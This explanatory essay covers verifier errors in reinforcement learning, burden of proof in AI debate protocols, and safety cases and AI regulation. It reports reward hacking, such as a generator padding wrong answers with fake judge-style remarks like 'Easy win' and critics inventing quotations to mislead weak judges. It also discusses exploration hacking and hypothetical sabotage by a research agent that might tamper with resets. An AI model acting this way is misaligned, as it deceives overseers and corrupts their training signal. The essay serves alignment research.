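If false rejections are the main problem, a developer can keep a strict verifier and have a second judge review only the answers it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mathematics. The main verifier was a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, and the second judge was a small AI model called TinyV.

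They also used the second judge to estimate how often the program wrongly rejected answers. Suppose the program accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. The second judge reviews a random 60 of the rejected answers and finds that 10 are right, which suggests that about 100 of the 600 are right. If all 400 accepted answers are right, the program has wrongly rejected about 100 of 500 right answers, or 20%.

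The training algorithm can then allow for the 20% of right answers that the program rejects, without having to identify them. It gives every accepted answer a weight of +0.2 and every rejected one −0.8. A right answer has an 80% chance of acceptance, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer that the program always rejects has a weight of −0.8. On average, training therefore penalizes only the wrong answers, and as they become less likely, the right ones become more likely.

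The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Program only | AI judge only | Program, with rejections reviewed | Program, with estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
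| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Overturning rejections helped only one of the four models, and only slightly, possibly because the second judge accepted some wrong answers that the program had rejected. Suppose the program accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and the second judge accepts 80% of the right answers it reviews and 20% of the wrong ones. Together they accept 98% of right answers but also 21% of wrong ones, so J falls from 0.89 to 0.77. A second review of rejections can only loosen the overall standard, since it gives wrong answers another chance to pass.

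Using the second judge only to estimate an error rate avoids most of this risk, because no single mistake by the judge causes a wrong answer to be rewarded. This approach did best for all four models. It was also robust when Cai and colleagues made the false rejection rate depend on the answer's format. They did not test it against a trick that the model could learn.

The evidence on overturning rejections is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report another study in which having TinyV review the answers a program had rejected raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. That study did not report how often TinyV accepted wrong answers, which a developer would need to know before relying on TinyV.

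### The case for a strict standard

Using a checker to train a model makes a false acceptance more harmful if the model can repeat the mistake, and a false rejection less harmful if the model can find another acceptable answer. Under Kaplan's formula, both changes support a stricter checker.

False acceptances are also harder to detect. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is generally not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. It also can't guarantee that a developer will reduce these errors without losing right answers. Reward can rise while correctness falls, as in the spreading-error example. Moya, Thornley and Lin propose checking whether a sample of answers is actually correct and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, checking only some answers still reduced accepted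 errors and increased correctness.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes verifiers that are nearly always right when they reject an answer but often wrong when they accept one. It recommends treating a rejected answer as a trusted example of a mistake, and an accepted answer only as one that nobody has yet shown to be wrong. Such verifiers vary greatly in how many mistakes they catch. The public tests for coding problems caught 82–91% of wrong answers, while an AI model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%, so its acceptance of an answer is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

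Direct comparisons of strict and lenient verifiers are less conclusive. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a small AI verifier trained a worse model than a larger one did. The small verifier accepted nearly all right answers, but it also accepted more wrong ones than the larger verifier. Each verifier was used in only one run, and the paper says its results do not establish that false acceptances are inherently more harmful. Cai's comparison is also inconclusive. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of problems the program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, while an AI judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones. The judge made more errors of both kinds, so its leniency may not explain the worse results.

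Developers can sometimes make a verifier stricter without rejecting more right answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers designed to fool deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted 83% of wrong answers to arithmetic problems because it treated the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero on the same cases. In a simple simulation of training, the faulty verifier rewarded 97% of answers, although only 15% were right. With the strict verifier, both figures were 76%.

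### Where strictness stops helping

A very strict verifier may give too few rewards to learn from. If it rejects all of a model's answers to a problem, they all score the same and the algorithm learns nothing. A model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts. If the verifier wrongly rejects half of all right answers, the chance of any reward falls to 18%. If the model never produces a right answer, training cannot start, whatever the standard. And if the verifier rejects everything in one subject, the model has no accepted answers to learn from and makes no progress there.

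Strict verifiers can also suppress valid but unusual answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based programs accept 86–93% of right answers in mathematics on average but only 35–58% in general science, where there are more ways to phrase the same answer. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Training against such a verifier teaches the model to use the format the verifier accepts. This may be harmless in arithmetic, but it could discourage a new method of proof.

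False rejections may be concentrated where correct answers are already rare. Gupta and Joshi discuss an AI verifier that had no answer key. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but fewer than 1% of those to the easiest quarter. Its average false rejection rate would not show that the verifier helped least with the problems the model most needed to learn.

Error rates can also change after the developer chooses the standard. The same survey describes a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. That comparison did not involve training, but Egashira's verifiers went from accepting some wrong answers to accepting nearly all of them within a single training run. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start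 and end of training.

Researchers disagree about which measure to optimise. Some recommend precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, while Rad and colleagues recommend J. Precision depends on the base rate, just as the share of convictions that are correct depends on how many defendants are guilty. If 5% of answers are right and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, only about a third of the accepted answers are right. J is still 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1), so the model should learn well if the errors are random. If the accepted wrong answers all contain the same phrase, the model may learn to use that phrase rather than to answer correctly, and neither measure would show this.

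Looking for such patterns before training is more useful. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact verifier in seven ways and trained models against each version. They could predict the type of failure by auditing the verifier and running a short pilot to see how often the reward reached its maximum. Zhang's even simpler audit used 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model to identify most of the exercises where weak tests would later reward wrong programs. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 exercises would have removed about half of the false acceptances.

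Checks during training may need to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step. This turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. A developer who stopped the checks then would still have a verifier that accepted any answer containing the trigger.

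## Placing the burden of proof in AI debate

In AI debate, a second AI is rewarded for pointing out mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to notice every one unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for training AI systems on questions too hard for the judge alone. They hoped that a judge could confirm a flaw more easily than find one. The judge may still be unsure after hearing both sides, so a debate, like a trial, needs a burden of proof. Designers usually set it indirectly, through the order of speeches, the judge's instructions and the rewards.

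### The burden inside a simple debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model with a simple form of debate. A generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and a critic argues against it. One model plays both roles and learns from both. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

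The generator has the harder task because it speaks first and must commit to a complete solution, while the critic can look for the solution's weakest point before responding. In a longer version of the debate, the generator also gets to rebut the critic, so it speaks last.

The critic only has to find a flaw, not supply the right answer. In one debate, the generator calculated the minimum of an expression by setting a variable to the edge of its supposed range. The critic objected that the variable could never reach that value. The judge tried at length to find the true minimum and failed, but still correctly ruled for the critic.

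A flaw in the reasoning is not always enough to reject a solution, however, because the verdict depends on the final answer, and a bad argument can reach the right answer. A judge who spots a flaw may therefore have to solve the problem independently. Kenton and colleagues think this loses some of debate's theoretical advantage. If any serious flaw were enough to reject a solution, the judge's task would be easier, but the generator would have a heavier burden.

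A judge who remains unsure must still name a winner. The instructions don't specify which side should get the benefit of the doubt, so the default depends on the judge model's own leanings. The one exception is that the judge must treat a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem or published result without proving it. The judge decides what counts as advanced. This rule puts a burden of production on the generator, which might otherwise invent a theorem that the judge has no means of looking up. It also means that a right answer can lose because the generator cited a real theorem without proving it. The rule also applies when there is no critic, so it cannot explain any difference the critic makes.

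The generator can't decline to answer either. Its instructions state that every problem is solvable, and leaving out the final answer earns a negative reward, which is worse than losing. A plaintiff who doubts her case can decide not to sue, but this generator always does better by guessing. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this worked no better than training without a critic.

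### Soundness and completeness

Theorists judge a debate's rules, or protocol, by two properties, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. A protocol is complete if a claimant with a true claim can always win by arguing honestly, and so avoid a false rejection, whatever the critic does. It is sound if a critic who follows the rules can, with overwhelming probability, defeat a false claim and so prevent a false acceptance, whatever the claimant does.

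A judge can easily achieve perfect soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or perfect completeness alone by accepting every claim. Neither depends on the proportion of claims that are true, because completeness concerns only true claims and soundness only false ones.

Both properties describe what a skilled and honest player could achieve. If a claimant explains a true claim badly and loses as a result, the judge has made a false rejection, even though the protocol may still be complete. Trained models often play badly, so researchers also have to measure how often the judge is wrong.

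Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 750 of 1,000 answers are right. If the judge accepts 675 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.68. If the judge later accepts 740 right answers and 200 wrong ones, it falls to 0.34. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 87.5% to 79%, because most answers are right and the judge accepts nearly all of them.

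The coefficient falls when either error becomes more common, so a reader also needs the generator's reward to tell which side the judge has started to favour. If the reward rises while fewer answers are right, the judge is probably accepting more false claims.

### What the critic added

When Kenton and colleagues trained the generator without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The generator learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or the critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%.

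In one example, the problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch. The generator overlooked some of the ways the last letter could arrive, so it answered 128 instead of the correct 704. It padded its solution with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name) and "Easy win", and the judge accepted the answer.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy remained near its peak. The table shows the highest accuracy under each method.

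| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the small gain at the peak less important than the stability afterwards. Developers would use debate mainly on tasks without an answer key, where they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so when to stop training.

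The comparison has some weaknesses. It uses three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep the two players stable. Slower learning may have delayed exploitation of the judge, independently of the critic.

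### When the critic wins too easily

These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A judge that always rules for the critic gives right and wrong answers the same reward, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy would then collapse during training.

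In separate runs, Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits prevented the collapse, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limits also have a drawback, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Telling the critic to be honest did not help. Trained critics behaved the same way whether they were instructed to confirm correct solutions or never to suggest that a solution was correct. They rarely conceded, and when they had no good objection they quibbled about the wording of the problem. The critic received whatever reward the generator lost, whether or not its objection was valid, and this mattered more than the instruction.

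The same pressure could improve the generator's behaviour. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give convincing wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win.

Suppose the critic objects to every solution, and the judge believes 90% of valid objections and 40% of invalid ones. The judge then accepts 60% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the critic learns to bluff so well that the judge also believes 90% of its invalid objections, the difference disappears. Telling the judge to reject any solution that leaves room for doubt would make bluffing easier, because the critic would only have to create some doubt.

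Weaker judges are easier for a critic to mislead. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator respond made the verdicts more reliable, although its rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly reports that debate improved on hearing from one AI alone only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

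In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, the judge became less reliable during training. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to mislead a weaker judge with spurious objections, yet the generator became more accurate. This is possible because a judge that accepts only 30% of right answers but 5% of wrong ones still rewards a right answer six times as often as a wrong one.

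Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by restricting its reasoning. But Kenton and colleagues' own critic also misled the judge until they limited the length of its output, so both experiments indicate that a critic rewarded only for winning will look for weaknesses in the judge.

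### Testing the burden separately

Kenton and colleagues report no run that changes only the default or only the threshold, so their results don't isolate the effect of the burden of proof. Adding a critic creates an opponent, but it also gives the judge more information and changes its instructions. Adding a rebuttal gives the generator the last word and the judge more to read.

Researchers could test the effect of the default by keeping the models, problems and word limits the same in every run and changing only the judge's instructions. They would tell the judge to vote for the critic when unsure in half of the runs, and for the generator in the other half. They would then report false acceptances and false rejections separately, along with the generator's accuracy.

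The threshold would be even easier to test because the judge already votes eight times. Suppose each vote has an 80% chance of favouring a right answer and a 30% chance of favouring a wrong one. The table compares the present rule with two stricter ones.

| Rule for the reward | Average reward for a right answer | Average reward for a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes won | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
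| 1 for at least six votes, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 1 for all eight votes, otherwise 0 | 0.17 | almost 0 | 0.17 |

But under the six-vote rule, the critic would take the whole reward by winning just three of the eight votes, so quibbles that now earn it a fraction of the reward could earn it much more. The table also assumes that every wrong answer has the same 30% chance. A trick that fools the judge almost every time will win all eight votes, and none of these rules will stop it.

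### Why the claimant should prove its answer

The generator has already worked through the problem, so it can usually explain a step with less effort than the judge would need to reconstruct it. In Kenton's experiments, the judge model solved only about two-thirds of the problems on its own. Under Hay and Spier's rule, such a difference in effort favours putting the burden of production on the generator, unless its answers are nearly always right.

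A gap in the generator's argument is also informative if the generator could easily have filled it. The critics in Kenton's experiments learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and these objections convinced the judge. The prospect of such objections gives a generator an incentive to include the missing steps from the start.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend a heavy burden on the grounds that developers using the trained model would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic. A misleading critique therefore does not directly harm users, as long as training still produces correct and well-behaved answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether the client is guilty or not. The comparison fits because the generator is the claimant and the critic resists its claim, but a lawyer, unlike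 the critic, would risk punishment for inventing quotations.

A weaker burden would require the generator only to do better than a rival. Kenton and colleagues tried this without a critic by showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, even if both were wrong. This resembles the comparison of stories in Allen and Pardo's account of civil trials. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed each solution separately. This preliminary test suggests that a claimant should have to show that its answer is correct, not just better than another.

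Sanchirico found that people have most reason to behave well when the other side must prove their misconduct. Applied to AI debate, this finding would instead put the burden on the critic to prove that the generator is wrong. That works only if the critic has the resources to produce the proof.

### True answers that are expensive to prove

An honest AI may know that something is true without being able to prove it to the judge with reasonable effort. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and can never prove a wrong answer. In mathematics it can prove 95% of its right answers, which leaves 40 right and 200 wrong answers unproven, so an unproven answer has only a 17% chance of being right. In open-ended research it might prove only 40% of its right answers. That would leave 480 right and 200 wrong answers unproven, so an unproven answer would still have a 71% chance of being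 right. A rule that rejects unproven answers would work well in mathematics but would discard most of the AI's right answers in open-ended research.

A model that can identify the right answer may still be unable to convince a judge of it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

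Long arguments also create what Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that in classic debate protocols, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. A dishonest debater can therefore use an obfuscated argument to force a draw.

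Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the critic has time to check 20 of them at random. If one step is wrong, the critic has a 98% chance of missing it. If the judge started at even odds between a valid argument and one with a single wrong step, the critic's failure to find a flaw would raise the probability that the argument is valid only to 50.5%.

Moving the burden does not solve this. If the critic must identify the wrong step, a flawed argument succeeds 98% of the time. If the claimant must have every step checked, a valid argument always fails because nobody has time to check them all. The judge sees almost the same debate whether the argument is valid or flawed, so the burden determines which error the judge makes but does not help it tell the two apart.

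### Withholding an answer

Prover-estimator debate is a protocol designed to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. Brown-Cohen and others introduced it in 2025, and Buhl and colleagues based their work on it. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The estimator can therefore express doubt about an argument without identifying which step is wrong.

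The protocol works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities do not change it much. Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its independent steps to be true. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Few estimators could tell 99% from 99.9%, so most could not say whether the conclusion was likely. An argument is much more stable if it needs only a majority of its supporting claims to be true and far more than a majority are.

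The protocol returns no answer when a question is unstable. Buhl and colleagues point out that instability therefore does not lead to false answers, but that the protocol would not be very useful if many important questions were unstable. A true claim that receives no answer is still not accepted, so the protocol gives up some completeness to preserve soundness.

Withholding a verdict does not remove the burden of proof, because somebody still has to decide what to do. If people act only on answers that the protocol accepts, withholding a verdict has the same effect as rejecting the answer, and the burden is on the AI. If they act on any answer that the protocol doesn't reject, the burden is on whoever doubts it. The difference between no verdict and a rejection could matter more in training, where a developer could leave the question out instead of teaching the model that a true answer was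 wrong.

Trained models may also behave differently from the ideal players in the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their study as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models.

### Penalising fragile arguments

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of stable questions. The claimant breaks a claim into smaller ones and states which of them are true. Both sides have already agreed how the smaller claims determine the original one. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in the smaller claims, the claimant loses. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues on that claim in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim directly.

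In one example, the claimant is an AI researcher defending a statistical assumption. The two sides agree that the assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the claimant says that 66 do, but the assumption is unjustified. Then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the claimant's 66 statements are false. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least about a 26% chance of picking a false one.

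| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest false statements if the claim is false | Critic's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

The limit on sensitivity works much like a standard of proof. If the rules require the critic to have at least a 25% chance of catching a false claim, the claimant needs 66 supporting papers, so an honest claimant with 55 would lose even though its claim was true. Lowering the requirement to 10% would let that claim succeed, but the critic would need more attempts to catch a false one. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to reject fragile arguments when each step relies on imprecise human judgment.

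Sensitivity is measured here by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. In this example, 1/ρ is the critic's chance of picking a false statement, so a 25% chance corresponds to a ρ of 4. For other ways of combining the smaller claims, a standard optimisation method gives both ρ and how often the critic should pick each claim.

The critic has to pick a false claim in every round, so its chance of success after *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 290 times would give the critic a 99% chance of catching a false claim at least once. If each claim depended on 99 smaller ones, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 final claims.

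This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. First, prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness only on average, so training could produce a claimant that is dishonest on a small fraction of questions. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol is sound for every individual question it covers. Second, honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, the critic could defeat any dishonest claimant, but might need a different, complicated strategy for each one. Li and colleagues expect this change to make training more stable.

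They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on these questions if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can obtain people's verdicts but cannot use any knowledge of how people reach them. Covering more questions would require assumptions about how human judgments relate to one another.

The rules also make it harder to bluff about whether an argument is too sensitive, because this can be calculated from the agreed way of combining claims and what the claimant has said. But someone still has to judge the last claim, and the guarantees assume that this judgment is correct. Breaking up the argument leaves less to judge, but a persuasive AI could still mislead the judge about the claim that remains.

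## Requiring proof that an AI system is safe

A judge can learn from a debate, at best, whether one answer is right. But a developer that wants to release an AI system, or let it run experiments unattended, has to show that the system as a whole will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers in safety-critical industries make this kind of argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting.

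A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer fails to show that the system is safe, it stays out of use, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same idea to development, so a developer should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train. "Safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and how sure they must be that the system stays within that limit.

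The argument gets harder to make as systems become more capable. For a weak system, the developer can argue that it cannot do serious harm. For a stronger one, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop the system from doing harm, or that the system would not try to. Researchers had already sketched safety cases based on inability and on safeguards by 2025, when Buhl and colleagues published the first detailed sketch of a case that a system would not try to do harm. Their case relies on training the system through debate.

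Developers have accepted part of this burden voluntarily. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The research organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that several companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. But companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacks adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

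In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. The timing matters because a system can do harm inside a company before it is released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers some internal uses, where a model might get around oversight. But a safety case for a training run is harder to write because the developer must predict what the system will be able to do by the end of the run.

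### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, doing work that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, in which the agent fakes data or plants false results.

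The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it this way while it is in use. To show that this makes the agent safe, the company has to defend four claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | A proof that affordable good strategies exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the agent is not avoiding better strategies | Nobody yet knows how to get reliable evidence that it is not avoiding better strategies |
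| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof that debate matches a much more thorough process, and trials of human judges | Judges may keep making the same mistake |
| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Proof that the continued training is set up correctly and updates the agent often enough | Continued training comes too late if a few mistakes can do great harm |
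| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take and how many the agent could manage | Errors may be subtle, or may add up across runs |

The gap in the first claim comes from exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model that never tries certain winning counterarguments will not learn to use them. As one test, Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. They expect researchers will also need new ways to examine the model's internal workings.

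The second claim uses an indirect argument because nobody can check the agent's answers against an answer key. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a simulated human judge rule on each one. Running it would take far too many resources, so the company would instead prove that debate gives nearly the same results, and argue separately that the exhaustive process finds the truth. The exhaustive process could still fail. Experienced researchers may know that a project is promising without being able to argue for it step by step. A false argument may also use a word in two senses in different places, and a judge who sees only the last step of each branch would miss the change.

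All four claims have to hold. Buhl and colleagues treat them as either true or false, but say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities. If a regulator is 90% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A regulator who applied a 90% standard to each claim separately could therefore approve a system on an argument with about a one-in-three chance of containing a false claim. The system might still be safe for some other reason, and Buhl and colleagues suggest combining independent arguments so that one can compensate for flaws in another.

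They do not think a developer could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

### How much judge error is tolerable

Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by the judges to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as a bias towards claims that appeal to the judges' emotions. They leave open how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

How low the rate of bad actions must be depends partly on how much harm the agent can do with a few of them. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and 0.1% of them are bad, independently of one another. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, the chance that a run contains enough of them is about one in ten million. If 1% of actions are bad, the chance is 54%. If sabotage takes only two bad actions, the chance is 26% even at the 0.1% rate. A developer could therefore meet the same standard of safety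 either with better judges or by giving the agent less power.

The calculation is too optimistic if the agent can choose when to make its mistakes. Over 100 runs, a 0.1% error rate allows 100 bad actions. That is one per run if they are spread evenly, but if the agent concentrates them in ten runs, it could succeed at sabotage in all ten. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result. They also rely on the resets to stop the agent from building up errors across runs, and acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets.

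The judges' error rate on ordinary claims also understates the problem. Suppose judges wrongly accept one kind of false claim, which makes up 1% of the claims in a test. An agent rewarded for winning debates may learn to make that kind of claim much more often. Egashira's near-miss verifier, which ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, shows how quickly this can happen. To estimate the judges' error rate against such an agent, a developer would have to test them on claims chosen by a trained agent, and repeat the test as the agent changes.

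Proving that an error rate is very low also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that judges are wrong less than 0.1% of the time, a developer would need about 3,000 test cases without a mistake. In mathematics, the developer could compare the judges' rulings with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may do worse on research questions. Where there are no known answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that the rulings look reasonable and avoid known biases, though this would miss any bias nobody has thought of.

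The sketch also has a version of the system debate the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate and a sound one has a 95% chance. With five independent debates, the false paper's chance falls to 0.03% and the sound one's to 77%. If all five debates share a bias, however, the false paper may pass every one, so repeating the debate makes the standard stricter but doesn't remove a systematic error.

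### When the evidence is inconclusive

Tests will often leave it unclear whether a system is dangerous. Suppose regulators review 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. The tests correctly identify 60 safe models and six dangerous ones, but are inconclusive for the other 34, of which 30 are safe and four dangerous. If developers have to prove safety, all 34 stay out of use, and the public loses 30 safe models. If the government has to prove danger, all 34 are released, including the four dangerous ones. By Kaplan's reasoning, blocking all 34 is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than 7.5 times as much harm as withholding a safe one.

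The rules that companies and governments have adopted or proposed differ in what happens to these unsettled cases.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety case | The developer, that the system is safe enough | The system stays out of use |
| OpenAI's precautionary decisions | OpenAI, that the model lacks a dangerous capability | OpenAI adds safeguards, and may still release the model |
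| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer has to obtain approval after government testing | The model stays out of use without approval |
| Draft AEGIS Act | The government, that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use |
| EU Product Liability Directive, in complex cases | The injured person, that a defect is likely, after which the manufacturer has to disprove it | The manufacturer pays |

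OpenAI has twice treated a model as dangerous because the company could not show otherwise. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it classified that model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it confirmed the "Critical" classification, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

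In both cases, a failed inability argument led to more safeguards. But a precautionary rule protects outsiders only as far as they can trust whoever applies it. OpenAI's presumption that the capability existed did not settle whether the safeguards were good enough to allow a release, and OpenAI decided that too.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, introduced by two American senators in 2025, would take the decision away from the developer. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), developers of advanced AI would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval, and would be fined $1 million a day for deploying one without complying. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

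#### The draft AEGIS Act

The draft AEGIS Act, which Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026, puts the burden of proof on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main conditions. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster that leaves over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or does damage worth upwards of $1 billion. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

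Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine the model. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), notes that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Kaplan's formula needs both losses, and a judge who weighed only the harm from an order would leave one out. A defender of the draft could reply that it already allows for the other loss by limiting orders to catastrophic risks.

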